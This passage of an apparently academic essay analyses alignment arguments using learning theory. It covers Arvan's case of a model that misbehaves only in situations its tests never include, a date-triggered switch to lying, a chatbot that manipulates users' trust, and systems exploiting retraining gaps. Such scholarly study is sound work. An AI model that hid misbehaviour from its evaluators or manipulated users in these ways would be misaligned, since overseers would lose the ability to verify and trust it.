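Arvan's second function passes such tests because it misbehaves only in a situation that the tests never include. Agnostic guarantees don't cover such a change in the inputs. The argument therefore depends on this change rather than on the number of possible functions. Its conclusion is also about what developers can verify, not how good the fit is. A truthful model would pass the same tests, and the argument doesn't show that developers can't build one.

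Arvan also claims that people would probably discover any misalignment in models only after it had caused harm. Smart and colleagues summarise the argument as giving "a vastly higher empirical probability" to misaligned behaviour, but counting functions doesn't determine how probable they are.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* concerns a related argument. In the comments, one reader pointed out that infinitely many programs can't all be equally likely. Another replied that the natural approach is to treat each bit of a program as a fair coin flip. This favours short programs, since each extra bit halves the probability. A condition that takes 40 bits to write, such as a date on which to start lying, would make a program about a trillion times less likely. But there are about a trillion possible 40-bit conditions, so the programs containing them could together be as likely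 as the simple program. Neither the number of functions nor their simplicity is therefore enough to determine how likely misbehaviour is.

Arvan proposes instead to control AI systems as societies control people, through police, military and social practices. But the same argument applies to people, since "obey the law until tomorrow, then stop" fits every law-abiding person's record. If deterrence works anyway, past behaviour must be some guide to future behaviour.

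Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a narrower claim. Training a system towards any fixed representation of values, such as a reward model or a written constitution, is not enough to keep it aligned as it becomes more capable and autonomous. The argument has three premises:

- Facts about what people choose don't determine what they ought to choose.
- Values such as liberty and equality have no common measure.
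- A capable system changes the world, so concepts that people defined before its deployment stop fitting.

Learning theory can't establish whether the first premise is true, though it does show that even a complete record of choices may fit several sets of values. The premise doesn't matter if the goal is only to predict choices. Spizzirri concedes that if objective moral facts exist, alignment becomes an estimation problem. Agnostic learning could then apply, but only with data that reflect those facts.

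The second premise resembles the limit on models with a single score, but comparisons may not reveal it. Suppose someone can't rank an honest answer against a kind one. They prefer a slightly clearer version of the honest answer to the original, but still can't rank it against the kind answer. No set of scores can represent this. If the honest and kind answers have equal scores, for example, the clearer answer must score higher than the kind one. But if a form forces the person to choose, they may pick at random. A model that predicts 50% would then have no approximation error on that comparison, even though it treats values that can't be ranked as equally good.

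The third premise has measurable consequences if the target is people's verdicts. In Spizzirri's example about consent, users may come to approve actions only because a chatbot has cultivated their trust, and a rule requiring explicit approval doesn't detect this. A developer could ask people the same questions before and after a system spreads. If 10% of the verdicts changed and a frozen model was wrong on 3% before, it would be wrong on at least 7% afterwards.

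Retraining reduces this error, but Spizzirri objects that it only replaces "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". The size of the error still depends on how quickly verdicts change. If 1% change each month, monthly retraining keeps the additional error to about one percentage point. Spizzirri accepts that frequent updates can keep the gap tolerable for now, but predicts that capable systems will learn to exploit it faster than developers can make updates. Learning theory can't settle that empirical question.

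Spizzirri claims that the known remedies undermine each other, but doesn't claim to prove that every fixed specification must fail. Spizzirri recommends systems whose values keep developing through interaction with people, and leaves open whether anyone can build one.

Spizzirri also cites a result by Yao that the set of safe policies has measure zero, which means that a policy chosen at random would almost certainly not be safe. But the correct threshold for Anna, $a = 0$, also has measure zero because it is a single point on a line, and a learner can get as close to it as the developer wants. A measure-zero result rules out safety in practice only if policies very close to the safe ones are also dangerous.

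### The claim that a large enough network leaves no gap

The argument that the gap can be closed starts from universal approximation. If human preferences are a continuous function of the input, some large enough network matches them almost perfectly.

The optimistic conclusion is right for predicting Ben's choices. A classifier that sees both answers needs only three cut-offs on the difference in length, at −200, 0 and 200 words. The approximation error is zero because the class of such rules contains Ben's, and the noise floor is zero because he answers consistently. The class has VC dimension 3, so about 300 comparisons, ignoring constants, reduce the error to 1%.

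But the theorem is only about what a network can represent. It doesn't remove the noise floor or the extra error that comes from requiring a network to give each answer a single score.

The theorem also doesn't specify how large the network must be. If an input consists of 20 numbers and we divide the range of each into ten intervals, we get $10^{20}$ cells. If a preference can vary independently from cell to cell, the network has to store a value for every cell and the learner needs data from every cell. Real preferences are probably much more regular, but then they are learnable because of that regularity, which the theorem doesn't establish.

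Guo compares direct preference optimisation with training through a separate reward model. According to Guo, when the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong by $\gamma$, the direct method loses at least on the order of $\gamma$, while the method with a separate model loses at most on the order of $\gamma^2$ if the reward network is wide enough. Guo assumes that the network's class contains a reward function within about $\gamma^2$ of the true one, but a network that can represent the truth may still not learn it.

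Training selects the function that best fits the data. Suppose the true difference between two answers is 1, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the better one a 73.1% chance of winning. If people answer at random 10% of the time, this chance falls to 70.8%. With unlimited data, both methods then learn a difference of 0.89. A wider network could represent the true difference of 1, but that value would fit the comparisons less well than 0.89. In Guo's simulations, the separate reward model did better at larger widths, but being able to represent the true difference doesn't explain why.

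A more careful version of the optimistic argument lets the network grow with the data. Hanneke and Moran's result on fixed distributions supports this version, because if the class is rich enough for $L^*$ to equal the noise floor, there is no permanent error in predicting choices beyond the noise. But the improvement may be extremely slow, and the result doesn't guarantee that a fast algorithm can achieve it.

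Even perfect predictions of a person's choices don't always determine which answer a chatbot should give. A classifier can predict all of Ben's cyclic choices, but whichever answer the chatbot gives, Ben would have preferred another.
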